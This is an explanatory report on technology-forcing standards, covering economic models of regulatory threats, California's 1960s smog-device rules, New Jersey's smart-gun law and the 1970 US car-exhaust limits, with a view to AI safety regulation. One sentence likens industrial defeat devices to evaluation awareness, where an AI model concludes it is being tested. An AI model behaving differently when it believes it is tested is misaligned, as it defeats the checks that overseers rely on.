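# Technology-Forcing Standards: Laws That Require More Than Industry Can Yet Do, and Whether AI Safety Rules Could Work the Same Way

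## What technology-forcing standards are, and the claim that enacted rules cap effort

A technology-forcing standard sets a binding deadline for reaching a level of performance that no product in ordinary commercial use yet achieves. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required car makers to cut exhaust pollution by 90% by the mid-1970s, although nobody was sure at the time how they would do it. Governments have since tried the approach on chemical plants, fuels and car safety equipment, with mixed results.

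In most regulation, officials look at what careful companies already do and make the others catch up. That is of little use if even the most careful company falls short of what the public needs, so legislators sometimes set technology-forcing standards, which require more than any company can yet do. One argument against these standards is that companies try hardest while a rule is only a prospect, and do only what it requires once it becomes law. If that is right, a government that wants more safety from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, might do better to threaten a law than to pass one.

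### Forcing, following and prescribing

*Co-evolution of Technology and Emissions Standards*, a chapter in a 2006 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls a standard technology-forcing if it sets an emissions limit and a deadline, leaves the choice of technology open, and can be met only with technology not yet developed for widespread commercial use. Someone must also have already shown that the technology is feasible in an experiment or a pilot demonstration. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) uses a starker definition, a standard that existing technology cannot meet.

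The pilot-scale condition matters because it reduces the risk that a standard will be unachievable. Turning a working prototype into something cheap and durable enough for every new car is an engineering job, and a deadline can plausibly speed it up. If no laboratory has anything that could lead to compliance, meeting the standard depends on a new invention. *Environmental Policy and Technological Change* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2002) points out that regulators can usually assume some improvement is possible but cannot know how much, so they must either set unambitious standards or risk setting unachievable ones. Legislators can reduce that risk with a suspension clause, which lets an official postpone a standard if companies cannot meet it despite good-faith effort.

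A technology-following rule avoids the gamble by requiring only what available technology can already do, or by taking effect only once the required technology exists. Amano and Ohashi study one example, Japan's Top Runner programme as applied to televisions, in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*. Officials find the most energy-efficient set on sale in a base year and require all makers to at least match its efficiency in a later target year. Europe took a similar approach to car exhaust. According to the National Academies, European governments required new emission controls only after those controls had succeeded in the US market.

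Best-available-technology rules are technology-following rules whose requirements tighten as technology improves. A large new power plant in the United States, for instance, may have to match the best pollution control that the permitting agency considers available at the time. When better equipment comes out, the requirement for the next plant goes up.

A design standard prescribes the device or method itself, as when US regulators required electric utilities to install scrubbers, which remove pollutants from smokestack gases. A performance standard for the same power plants would cap their emissions and let the operators choose a scrubber, cleaner coal or something new. Either kind can be technology-forcing, because a legislature can demand a result that nobody has achieved or a device that nobody has finished developing. Demanding a particular device is riskier, because the legislature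 has to be right about which solution will work as well as when it will be ready.

### The cap claim

The argument against enacting rules, which this report calls the cap claim, is that companies then do only the minimum the rules require. It assumes that companies do whatever is cheapest. While a rule is pending, that can mean acting early, because a company that improves on its own may persuade officials to drop or soften the rule. Once the rule is enacted, companies can no longer avert it, so they lose that reason to do more than the minimum.

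The opening premise is roughly true of companies, though it has exceptions. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US federal law required belts, according to AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation*. Companies also miss available savings. AI Frontiers gives an example from safety culture, and Sinclair-Desgagné (1999), in *Remarks on Environmental Regulation, Firm Behavior and Innovation*, gives one from accounting, a pollution-prevention programme at the manufacturer 3M that produced 3,000 projects and saved about $530 million between 1975 and 1992. A company that overlooks such savings is not minimising its costs, and a new rule may prompt it to look again. Sinclair-Desgagné warns that such outcomes are not the norm, so the premise still holds as a tendency.

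There is good evidence that pending rules can push companies to act. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1995), in *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, give the example of Klaus Töpfer, a German environment minister who threatened to make car makers take back the two million cars that Germans scrapped each year. The car makers, Volkswagen above all, hurried to set up efficient systems for dismantling cars. Economists call the prospect of a rule not yet enacted a regulatory threat, and companies may try to avert or soften the rule by acting first.

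Enacting a rule does not necessarily remove the reward for exceeding it, because the government can still threaten a stricter one, and a company that has met the first rule may expect the second. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a literature review from a Washington think tank, lists that expectation among twelve conditions that make companies more likely to respond to a rule with new technology. Jaffe and colleagues come close to endorsing the claim that enactment removes the reward. They write that businesses have no financial incentive to exceed the target when a regulation targets technologies instead of emission levels.

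The conclusion that effort falls to the minimum can mean that effort under an enacted rule stays at existing practice (the strong version) or that it stops at whatever the rule requires (the weak version). The strong version assumes that legislators will set the minimum at what companies already do, a premise its supporters tend to leave unstated. Without that premise, the argument is a reason to set strict rules rather than avoid them, because companies that do only what the law requires would have to do more under a stricter law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model with a similar split. In it, a weak minimum placed only on the firms that adapt AI models for particular uses can lower safety, while stronger standards on both those firms and the model developers can raise it.

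One good case would disprove the strong version of the claim, which says that effort never rises above existing practice. The enacted standard must have gone beyond every product on sale, and companies must then have developed and sold something that met it. The research itself, and not just the product launch, should have begun or accelerated because of the law. Amano and Ohashi warn that a jump in quality when a standard arrives does not prove that innovation sped up, because companies may have had the better product ready and kept it back. The weaker version describes only a tendency, so one exception doesn't refute it, and failures count as much as successes in testing it.

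The weak version is harder to refute. Refuting it would require examples of companies that kept improving well past an enacted limit when they expected no stricter rule and customers paid nothing extra for the improvement. A company that keeps its products exactly at the legal limit when it could do better at little cost is evidence for the weak version.

### Threats as the better instrument

Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné make the most explicit case for holding a rule in reserve. They model a game between a government and one domestic polluter. In each period, the government first decides whether to enact a strict standard. If it does, the game ends. If it waits, the firm decides whether to pay for a round of research into its own cleaner technology. Developing the technology takes two successful stages, and either can fail. The firm does best if the standard arrives when its technology is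 ready and worst if the standard arrives before then. The government prefers regulating at once to leaving things as they are, but it would rather regulate a firm that is ready.

The result depends on the cost of research. For the final stage, let *k* be the cost of one attempt, *q* its chance of success, *u* the firm's gain from finishing, *w* its loss if the standard comes first, and *δ* the factor by which the firm discounts a payoff one period away.

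- If *k* is at most *δqu*, research pays for itself and the government can simply wait.
- If *k* is *δq*(*u* + *w*) or more, no threat is strong enough, and the government regulates immediately.
- In between, the government regulates with some probability each period, just high enough to keep the firm willing to do research. Success now brings the gain *u* and also takes away the risk of losing *w*.

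In that middle range, the threat of regulation achieves what neither waiting nor legislating would. The government becomes less likely to regulate after the firm completes a stage of research. In the model, the firm does more research when the government places a higher value on immediate regulation, and less when it places a higher value on the success of its home industry. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné warn that governments that show too much concern for domestic companies are "taken hostage".

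The result depends heavily on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the firm stops its research after enactment because it then licenses a foreign technology that already exists. The strict standard was therefore achievable from the start, so the enacted rule in this model is a technology-following rule. If no technology anywhere could meet the standard, the firm would have nothing to license and would have to do research or miss the deadline. The model is a sound argument for preferring threats to enacted rules of the first kind, but it does not apply to technology-forcing standards.

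The case that inspired it supports the same conclusion. In the 1980s the French car maker Peugeot was developing a "lean-burn" engine, which would pollute less at the source, while Germany pressed for catalytic converters. France delayed for years to protect the project, then finally imposed the European limits, which ended it. Sinclair-Desgagné concludes that a threat must be credible and needs commitment beyond the term of any one government. But the three-way catalytic converter, which Peugeot had to adopt instead, had come to market under the American limits. The French government could threaten its industry with a known solution because a law enacted in another country had produced one.

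### Hiding progress, or using it against rivals

If officials can revise an existing rule, a company that makes a breakthrough shows them that a stricter rule is feasible. This gives companies an incentive to hide or delay improvements, which is known as the ratchet effect. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné compare it to the position of prisoners of war, who learn that working hard today only shows their captors how much to demand tomorrow. Best-available-technology rules create this incentive almost by design. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, applied the idea to technology-forcing rules for cars. In his model, a car industry that makes its research decisions jointly does too little research, because the regulator cannot commit to a standard and does not know what the industry can do.

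An industry is seldom a single actor, however, and Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, showed how much that can change. A firm that finds a cheap way to comply may *want* a stricter rule, because the rule will cost its competitors more. In Puller's model the regulator announces a standard, firms do research to make compliance cheaper, the regulator looks at the results and resets the standard, and then the firms compete for customers. He solved it numerically:

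| | Regulator bound by its first standard | Regulator free to revise |
|---|---|---|
| One firm: share of pollution damage per unit that the standard removes | 90% | 77% |
| One firm: research effort | 0.12 | 0 |
| Two firms: share of pollution damage per unit that the standard removes | 98% | 97% |
| Two firms: research effort | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A lone firm facing a flexible regulator does no research at all. Adding one competitor removes most of the problem, because a firm that holds back risks leaving the advantage to its rival. When one firm has moderately higher compliance costs than the other, a flexible regulator can even get more research than a bound one. But the incentive depends on each firm keeping its invention to itself. If four-fifths of what one firm learns leaks to the other, research drops back to zero. Puller acknowledges that these results depend on the functions and values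 he chose, so the table illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate for any real industry.

Real companies have behaved this way. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. The chemical company DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for ozone-damaging chemicals, and supported an international phase-out that smaller producers were poorly placed to survive. The oil company Unocal, which had invented a cleaner petrol, went furthest. It gave California regulators its research without mentioning that it had applied for patents. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with those patents, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from other refiners that infringed them.

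The Japanese television programme offers evidence on whether companies hold back or push the standard up. Amano and Ohashi modelled which televisions manufacturers chose to sell around the time officials set the 2012 standard, then simulated what the companies would have done under other rules. They found widespread holding back and no sign that any company gained from pushing the standard up. They attribute this to the manufacturers' similar costs, which meant that a tougher rule would have hurt the innovator about as much as its rivals. This should worry anyone who counts on competition to cure the ratchet effect. However, the Japanese rule turned the best product on sale directly into the future minimum. A technology-forcing standard fixed in advance does not penalise a good product in that way, unless officials can loosen it when companies say they cannot comply.

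### A worked example

Suppose a firm faces a 40% chance of a rule that would cost it $100 million, and it can avert the rule for certain by spending $30 million on voluntary improvements. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $40 million, so the firm spends the $30 million. If the legislature then enacts a minimum that the firm already meets, further spending would avert nothing, so the firm spends nothing. On these assumptions, the strong version of the claim that enacted rules cap effort is correct.

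The rule could instead be a technology-forcing standard. Meeting it would take $200 million of research, which would be sure to succeed, and missing it would cost $1 billion if officials enforced it.

| Situation | Cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of a $100 million rule | $30 million | $40 million | Act early |
| Enacted minimum that the firm already meets | Any amount | 0 | Spend nothing |
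| Forcing standard, 50% chance of enforcement | $200 million | $500 million | Do the research |
| Forcing standard, 10% chance of enforcement | $200 million | $100 million | Wait |

The firm does the research if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 20%, the point at which the expected penalty equals the cost of the research. It then spends several times what it spent because of the threat, while still acting only in its own interest. If the probability falls below 30%, the $30 million is no longer worth spending.

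Research is never certain to succeed, which weakens the firm's incentive to do it. The research pays only if the chance of success, times the chance of enforcement, times the penalty, exceeds the cost. With a 50% chance of success, the firm needs to expect enforcement with a probability above 40%. With a 20% chance or less, the research isn't worthwhile even if enforcement is certain. The pilot-scale condition in the National Academies' definition matters because a technology that has already worked at pilot scale is more likely to succeed.

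Officials also have to notice the failure before they can enforce the rule. If they catch half of all violations and punish 30% of those they catch, the probability of punishment is 15%, and the firm waits. Companies can make detection less likely with a defeat device, which is hardware or software that makes a product perform better in the official test than in normal use. Testers of AI models face a related problem called evaluation awareness, in which a model concludes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested.

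The hardest part is that the chance of enforcement depends on what the companies do. A regulator can fine one company that falls behind, but it cannot easily shut down a whole industry, so if every company misses the deadline, the likely outcome is an extension. Each firm should therefore ask how probable enforcement would be if nobody complied, and the answer may well be under 20%. If one company does comply, enforcement against the others becomes more likely, because officials can point to a product that works. ITIF lists credible enforcement as a favourable condition, along with higher authorities being unlikely to force the regulator to relax the standard.

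### Is a distant deadline a rule or a threat?

A technology-forcing standard usually requires nothing on the day it becomes law, because its limit may not take effect for five or ten years. Until then, a company weighs a penalty that may never arrive, just as it would weigh a bill that may never pass. *Technology-forcing through environmental regulation* (Nentjes, de Vries and Wiersma, 2007) describes the regulator's trade-off, in which a stricter standard brings cleaner air but also a longer wait and more doubt about whether anyone can meet it. A longer wait gives engineers more time, but it also gives companies more chances to seek a delay, through elections and hearings.

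Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné recognized the dilemma this creates. If a new rule's date depends on whether the industry is ready, companies gain by delaying. If the date is fixed, a government that cares about its industry will want to postpone it when nobody is ready in time. Enactment still shifts the burden of acting from the rule's supporters, who had to win a vote to bring it into force, to its opponents, who must now win a postponement to stop it from taking effect.

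Someone who believes the cap claim could therefore count every successful technology-forcing standard as a successful threat. That would preserve the theory but undermine its practical advice, because lawmakers made the threat by passing the law. The reading is still fair, and it leads to predictions. If such a standard works only as a threat, companies' research should vary with the odds of a postponement and decline once the limit takes effect, unless a stricter one is coming. If the standard also works as a rule, some of the effort should continue after the deadline, because companies must still meet the limit with every product they sell and will look for cheaper ways to do it.

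## Rules that start only when the technology exists: California smog devices and New Jersey smart guns

A legislature that fears setting an impossible deadline can instead have the duty begin a fixed time after a suitable product appears. California did this for car exhaust in 1960, and New Jersey did it for handguns in 2002. Both laws are technology-following rules, but their supporters also hoped that the prospect of a guaranteed market would encourage companies to develop the product. Companies outside the car industry did so in California, but the New Jersey law gave its opponents a reason to keep smart guns out of the shops.

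### California waits for two devices

In 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, asked the county's lawyer whether the county could require smog controls on new cars. The lawyer replied that such a rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market, according to *Before the Muskie Act*, a timeline on the car-history website Ate Up With Motor. California's 1960 law avoided this problem by creating a board to certify devices and making exhaust controls compulsory on most new cars one year after the board had approved at least two. State health officials had already set ambitious limits, which meant cutting hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by 80% and carbon monoxide by 60%, so only the timing depended on the technology.

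The car makers could have triggered the law themselves. In March 1962 Chrysler's engineers concluded they could meet the limits with a fairly cheap set of engine adjustments, the Cleaner Air Package. The same month, General Motors and Ford reported progress on pumps that inject air into the exhaust to burn off pollutants. Chrysler applied for certification in October 1963. But the law required two approvals before it took effect, and no other car maker had an obvious reason to seek the second.

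The industry's own arrangements also discouraged any company from going first. From 1955, members of its trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, shared pollution-control technology without royalties. In 1958 an association committee endorsed a single announcement and adoption date for any smog device, so that no company could gain a publicity advantage. Puller's model suggests that free sharing can remove a firm's reason to do research. American Motors, for example, switched to Chrysler's package during the 1967 model year and owed Chrysler nothing for it.

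In January 1964 the committee expected the board to approve two devices soon, and it resolved that members should aim to delay compliance until the 1967 models. An internal memo of March 9 described the objective as "holding the line". It proposed that, if the board approved two catalytic converters, the companies should say they had too little engineering time to fit them to 1966 models. The association announced the 1967 goal the next day. According to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, the companies told the state that 1967 was the earliest they could manage.

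On June 17 the board certified four devices, all from outside the car industry. Three were catalytic converters, which pass exhaust over a material that helps turn pollutants into harmless gases. Each came from a partnership between two companies, such as W.R. Grace and Norris Thermador. The fourth was an afterburner from American Machine and Foundry. The certifications made exhaust controls compulsory for the 1966 models. In August the four main car makers announced that they would fit their own controls to most of their 1966 California cars after all.

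The car makers had cut a year from their schedule in two months. They probably invented little in that time, since they had described the basic methods in 1962. The outsiders' devices forced them to start selling technology they already had.

The suppliers gained nothing from this, because no car maker adopted any of the four devices for new cars. Dexter reports that Chrysler's system cost less than the suppliers' devices, but that the other car makers' systems cost the same as the suppliers'. The car makers may have had engineering reasons for their choice, since the lead in petrol damaged catalysts. A state report in 1967 concluded that the rejection had removed much of the stimulus for car makers to develop devices further. A supplier that has seen certified devices go unsold has less reason to develop another, and without that competition car makers are under less pressure to improve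 their own.

The early start also achieved less than the state had hoped. Los Angeles County reported in November 1966 that more than half of 532 cars tested with the new controls exceeded at least one of the limits. Their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which the state did not yet regulate, had risen. The car makers blamed poor maintenance.

In the same years, the threat of ordinary regulation quickly got car makers to adopt a simpler device, a valve that feeds leaking crankcase gases back into the engine. In November 1959, when California officials were about to announce exhaust standards, the car makers volunteered to fit the valve to all new cars sold there. American Motors' research director admitted in a memo that the timing was meant to "possibly slow down any regulatory action". After a federal official threatened national legislation in 1961, the car makers extended the promise to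 the whole country. But during the 1964 model year Ford removed the valve from most of its cars, except in states that required it, and did not restore it until March 1965.

### What the antitrust case alleged and what it settled

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the trade association and the four main car makers for conspiring to eliminate competition in pollution controls. According to a Time magazine report from the time, the government claimed that executives had lied when they said it would be "technologically impossible" to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that they changed course only because outside companies had developed similar devices. The government also accused the companies of using their licensing agreement to hold down the prices they would pay outsiders for patents. The car makers denied any wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage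 the joint research that the government claimed to want.

No court decided whether the allegations were true. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months and returned no indictment, according to the federal court in Los Angeles in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The two sides then negotiated a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order. Several states, counties and cities tried to block it because they wanted either a trial or an admission of liability, which they could have used to claim damages of their own. The companies refused to settle on those terms, and the judge approved the decree in October 1969 without an admission.

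The decree ended the licensing agreement. It also barred the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) kept a ban on agreements to delay installing devices, repeated that there had been no trial or finding, and set the order to expire after five years.

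The internal memos are limited evidence, because prosecutors chose the extracts and the companies never had to answer them at a trial. Ate Up With Motor takes them from a Justice Department memorandum that recommended criminal charges, which a congressman placed in the public record in 1971. The public sequence of March, June and August 1964 does not depend on the memos, and Dexter describes it without mentioning a conspiracy. Even without an agreement, each car maker had its own reason not to supply the device that would trigger the requirement, though an agreement would have made waiting safer.

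### New Jersey waits for one gun

A personalised handgun, or smart gun, is designed to fire only for an authorised user, which could stop a child or a thief from using it. Stephen Teret, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, helped draft a model law requiring the technology in 1996, and advised the New Jersey campaigners whose bill followed. He told Parloff (2015), in *Smart guns*, that he thought such a law would assure manufacturers of a viable market.

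The law of 2002, the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130*, set out these steps:

- The state attorney general reports every six months on whether personalised handguns are available. They count as available once one manufacturer has delivered one production model to a licensed dealer in any US state.
- About two years after a positive report, the state police start to draw up a list of approved models, for which they have up to six months.
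- About six months after the list comes out, dealers may sell no other new handguns, apart from antiques and guns for police, the military and certain competitions.

One smart gun on sale anywhere in the country could therefore lead, within about three years, to a ban on nearly all other handgun sales in New Jersey. The gun had to meet normal reliability standards, but the law set no maximum price and did not require a choice of models. David Kopel, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, argued in MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014) that nobody in the gun business would want to sell a smart gun, knowing that the sale would impose a handgun ban on New Jersey.

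The German company Armatix tried to sell a smart gun anyway. Its iP1 pistol fired only within ten inches of a special watch, which the owner unlocked with a code. It cost $1,798, about three times the price of many handguns. In February 2014 the Oak Tree Gun Club near Los Angeles put it on display, according to Armatix's US head, Belinda Padilla. Within days of a newspaper story about the launch, the club had removed the gun and painted over Armatix's shooting range. The club's owner later denied ever selling the pistol.

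Andy Raymond, a Maryland dealer, announced in May that he would stock the pistol. He received death threats, spent a night guarding his shop after a caller vowed to burn it down, and immediately dropped the plan. In WHYY's *That time a Second Amendment advocate agreed to sell a ‘smart gun’*, he said that some customers never came back. A Nebraska dealer began selling some of the pistols in January 2015, but kept his surname and town secret.

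Fortune (2015) reported that by that May Armatix was in a restructuring similar to American bankruptcy. The failed launches probably added to its troubles, but the company had already lost about €14 million over 2011 and 2012.

The iP1 turned out not to count as a personalised handgun under the law. In November 2014 the attorney general reported that such guns were still unavailable. NRA-ILA's *N.J. Attorney General Rejects Brady Campaign Bid to Trigger Handgun Ban* (2014), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, the main US gun-rights group, says he reasoned that anyone holding the pistol close enough to the watch could fire it, so it was not limited to authorised users. The protesters could not have known this in advance. The Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, had sued that May to make the attorney general declare that the pistol did trigger the law, which can only have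 confirmed the protesters' fears.

Smart guns faced other obstacles besides the law. Parloff points out that many gun groups opposed them before anyone had conceived of the law. In 2000 the manufacturer Smith & Wesson promised the federal government, as part of a wider deal on gun safety, to put the technology in all new models within three years. The boycott that followed led the company to lay off 125 of the 725 workers at its main plant. Buyers also doubted that electronics would work in an emergency.

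A lawyer for the gun makers' trade association warned that a manufacturer that perfected a smart gun might be sued by people claiming its ordinary guns were defective. Liability law can therefore work as an availability trigger too, because proof that a safer design is feasible helps people sue over the old one.

Still, the law's sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, conceded in 2014 that it had become an obstacle to smart guns. She offered to repeal it if the National Rifle Association agreed not to obstruct the technology, but got no reply. The 2002 mandate remained law until 2019 but never took effect.

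The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019) replaced the ban with a much smaller duty. A state commission keeps a list of approved smart guns, and within 60 days of the first listing every gun dealer must offer at least one for sale. Dealers can still sell ordinary handguns. The penalties are a fine of up to $500 for a first offence, a fine of up to $1,000 for a second, and then a six-month licence suspension.

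The new law's requirement still starts only when a smart gun is available, and at least one company has avoided triggering it. Kai Kloepfer, who runs the smart-gun maker Biofire, told The Trace (2023) that he had no plans to submit his gun to the commission, though he was willing to sell it elsewhere. The commission's approval would require more than 300 shops to stock the gun. Maryland approved Biofire's gun in December 2024, and the Maryland State Police (2026) counted three smart guns on sale as of June 2026. That timing fits the view that the old mandate had held the market back, but the reason may instead be that the guns improved.

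### Who gains by starting the clock

Suppose a new device would earn an established company $20 million, but selling it would trigger a rule that costs the company $100 million. The company does better by keeping the device off the market. This is an extreme form of the ratchet effect, because the law tightens the requirement automatically, without a new decision by officials. Companies can then put less effort into developing the technology than they would have with no law, which is worse than even the strong version of the cap claim predicts.

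An outsider that sells no older product can earn the $20 million without bearing the cost, and it may earn far more once the rule takes effect. California's suppliers were in this position, and so was Armatix, which for a time might have been the only company allowed to sell new handguns to the public in New Jersey. Yet only the California suppliers triggered their state's rule, so a motive to supply the device isn't enough to trigger one.

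The outcomes differed partly because the companies needed cooperation from different groups. California's suppliers needed only a state board's approval, which the car makers could not block. Armatix needed shops to sell its gun, and the shops depended on customers who hated the law. Those customers could not prevent every delivery, as the Nebraska dealer showed, but they could deter most dealers from selling the gun.

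A legislature can keep an availability trigger but make it harder to block. New Jersey's 2019 law lets a "manufacturer or other entity" apply for approval, so a gun-safety group could in principle submit a gun against its maker's wishes if the group paid for the tests. Governments can also reward the first company to adopt a technology. Early in 1964, after Chrysler began supplying cars with its Cleaner Air Package, Los Angeles County said it would buy only such cars for its fleet of 4,000 vehicles. Ford soon fitted exhaust controls to some of the cars it sold to the county, months before the state required them.

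A fixed date removes most of the incentive to hold back technology, because the duty takes effect whether or not the technology is on sale. Exceptions can restore that incentive. A duty that applies only "as far as technically feasible", a phrase found in some AI rules, gives companies less reason to find out what is feasible. A suspension clause has a similar weakness, because an industry with nothing to sell by the deadline has a strong case for more time.

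## The 1970 US limits on car exhaust

Ten years after California tied its exhaust rule to the arrival of approved devices, Congress set deadlines that applied whether or not anyone had a device to sell. The Clean Air Act amendments of December 31, 1970, required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed, and cars of the 1976 model year to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) translated these cuts into limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides, which each car had to meet for five years or 50,000 miles. A company that sold cars without certification risked a penalty of up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost.

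### Working backwards from public health

Federal officials had based earlier limits on what they thought was feasible. According to *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970* (Greco, 1971), Congress instead started from what people's health required, and brought the limits that health officials had planned for 1980 forward to 1975. The National Academies quote Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's chief sponsor, as accepting that industries would be "asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time". Senator Robert Griffin of Michigan, the centre of the car industry, accused Muskie's subcommittee of playing "economic roulette" with millions of jobs. Muskie replied that he would rather play Russian roulette with the car makers than with the people trapped in polluted cities.

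Car makers disputed that deeper cuts were necessary or feasible. In 1969 Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, gave fellow engineers a paper called "We've done the job—What's next?". Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, reports that Heinen called exhaust "not the health problem it has been made out to be" and put the national cost of further reductions at $10 billion. Ford told Congress in 1970 that if the cuts became law, existing technology "would not permit us to continue to produce cars after January 1, 1975", according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

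Ford was right about the technology of 1970, but the relevant question was how far engineers could get in four years. Muskie's subcommittee drew on other evidence but held no hearings specifically on that question before it chose the date.

As a safeguard, Congress included a suspension clause that let the head of the EPA postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year. He had to find that a delay was essential to the public interest or to public health, that the companies had made every good-faith effort to meet the limits, and that they had shown the technology was unavailable. He could not grant a delay if a National Academy of Sciences study, then underway, indicated that the technology was available. A similar clause covered the 1976 limit on nitrogen oxides.

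### How an oxidation catalyst works

The car makers' best hope was the catalytic converter. California had certified three versions in 1964 against weaker limits. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons are both products of incomplete burning, and the converter finishes burning them after they leave the engine. Hot exhaust flows through a canister of ceramic pellets or a ceramic honeycomb, thinly coated with platinum and similar metals. On the metal surface, the pollutants react with oxygen far more readily than in the open pipe, turning carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. A pump often adds air to the exhaust to supply the oxygen. The EPA estimated in 1973 that even a mediocre catalyst could destroy about 80% of the carbon monoxide and half of the hydrocarbons that reached it.

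The reaction does not use up the metal, but lead ruins it. Regular petrol in 1970 contained about 2.4 grams of lead per gallon, which refiners added to stop engines from knocking. When that petrol burns, lead coats the catalyst, so the exhaust can no longer reach the metal. Car makers did not make the fuel, so the limit on cars could work only if refiners also changed their petrol. The 1970 law gave the EPA power over fuels that interfered with emission controls, and the agency required petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon to be generally available by July 1974.

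### The EPA refuses a delay

Volvo applied for a one-year suspension in March 1972. Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester soon followed. The EPA held three weeks of hearings in April and collected results from 500 test vehicles. Only one, a Chrysler, had met both 1975 limits, and only if the agency ignored some high readings that it blamed on engine faults. No car had met the limits over the full 50,000 miles. These figures come from *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the EPA's decision.

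The catalyst makers were more optimistic than the carmakers. Engelhard Minerals and Chemicals said that its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles and that it saw no reason the device could not last 50,000. Ford, which had helped develop the converter, objected that Engelhard had used completely lead-free petrol and a special ash-free oil, and that drivers would not be able to buy either in 1975. On May 12 William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, refused all five applications.

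Later that year Engelhard announced that a converter had lasted the full 50,000 miles. Ford repeated its objections and added that the test had not followed the EPA's driving cycle. The objections were fair, because even traces of lead shorten a catalyst's life. But Dexter reports that Ford had by then contracted to buy up to 60% of its converters for the 1975 to 1977 models from Engelhard, so it evidently thought the device was worth using in its cars.

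Each side had an interest in the answer, since Engelhard could sell converters only if the limits survived and the car makers could avoid the expense if they did not. The antitrust settlement of 1969 had stopped the car makers from sharing their research. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that nobody knew how far the technology had come until the EPA's hearings brought the results together. The suspension clause gave companies a reason to claim they could not meet the limits, but it also made them show their test data to the agency and their suppliers.

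The refusal kept the companies working to the original date. By early 1973 they had made the long-term commitments to factories and tools needed to fit catalysts to all their 1975 cars, even though engineers were still designing the converters. Ruckelshaus described this progress in his second decision, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). Of the six General Motors cars that had completed 50,000 miles, three still met the limits and two more almost did. This supports Gerard and Lave's view that how officials carry out a technology-forcing rule strongly affects what it achieves.

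### Honda's engine

Honda met the limits without a catalyst. Its CVCC engine ignites a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, and the flame spreads into a much leaner mixture in the main part of the cylinder. The fuel burns more completely, which leaves less carbon monoxide and fewer hydrocarbons. In December 1972 the EPA certified that the engine met the 1975 limits, and every Honda the agency tested passed easily. Honda also reported success with a modified Chevrolet Vega, a small American car, whose fuel economy improved.

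This was awkward for companies that had called the limits unachievable, and both Ford and Chrysler bought licences. But they could not switch in time. Ruckelshaus estimated that the other car makers would need well over five years to retool their factories. A converter, by contrast, could be fitted to the exhaust of an engine they already made. He thought that large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the limits if American companies had started developing other engines in early 1971, though he admitted this was hindsight.

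Congress had expected the law to push companies towards new kinds of engine, but the D.C. Circuit noted that most of the industry's work had focused on converters. The deadline was probably part of the reason, since four years was enough time to add a part to a car but not to replace the engine across a whole industry. The companies' existing investment, worth billions of dollars, also gave them a reason to choose converters.

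### Two possible mistakes

Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester challenged the refusal in court. The EPA had no 50,000-mile results that met the limits, so it relied on a forecast. Its staff took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, when a new engine is broken in, and multiplied them by a factor for wear.

The EPA's factors for Ford's cars were about 0.8, which implied that the exhaust would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would finish at 0.24 grams under the EPA's factor, within the limit of 0.41, but at 0.75 grams under the Academy's. General Motors had done little testing of the type of catalyst the EPA thought best, so the staff estimated its performance on GM cars from tests done mainly on Fords.

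In February 1973 the court ruled that the EPA had not shown that its forecast was reliable. How much proof the agency needed depended on which mistake would do more harm, and the judges compared the two:

- **A delay that proves unnecessary.** Cars would be dirtier than they had to be for one year. The Academy expected the effect on total emissions to be small, because 1974 models already emitted 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars.
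- **A refusal that proves wrong.** Companies might be unable to sell enough cars, in a country where about one job in seven depended on car production. If the new models also cost more and drove badly, people might keep their older, dirtier cars for longer.

George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that refusing a delay was the safer choice because the agency could correct it. If nobody could meet the limits by 1975, the companies could apply again and the EPA could relax them. But if the EPA granted an unnecessary delay, it could not suddenly require a company that had relied on it to comply.

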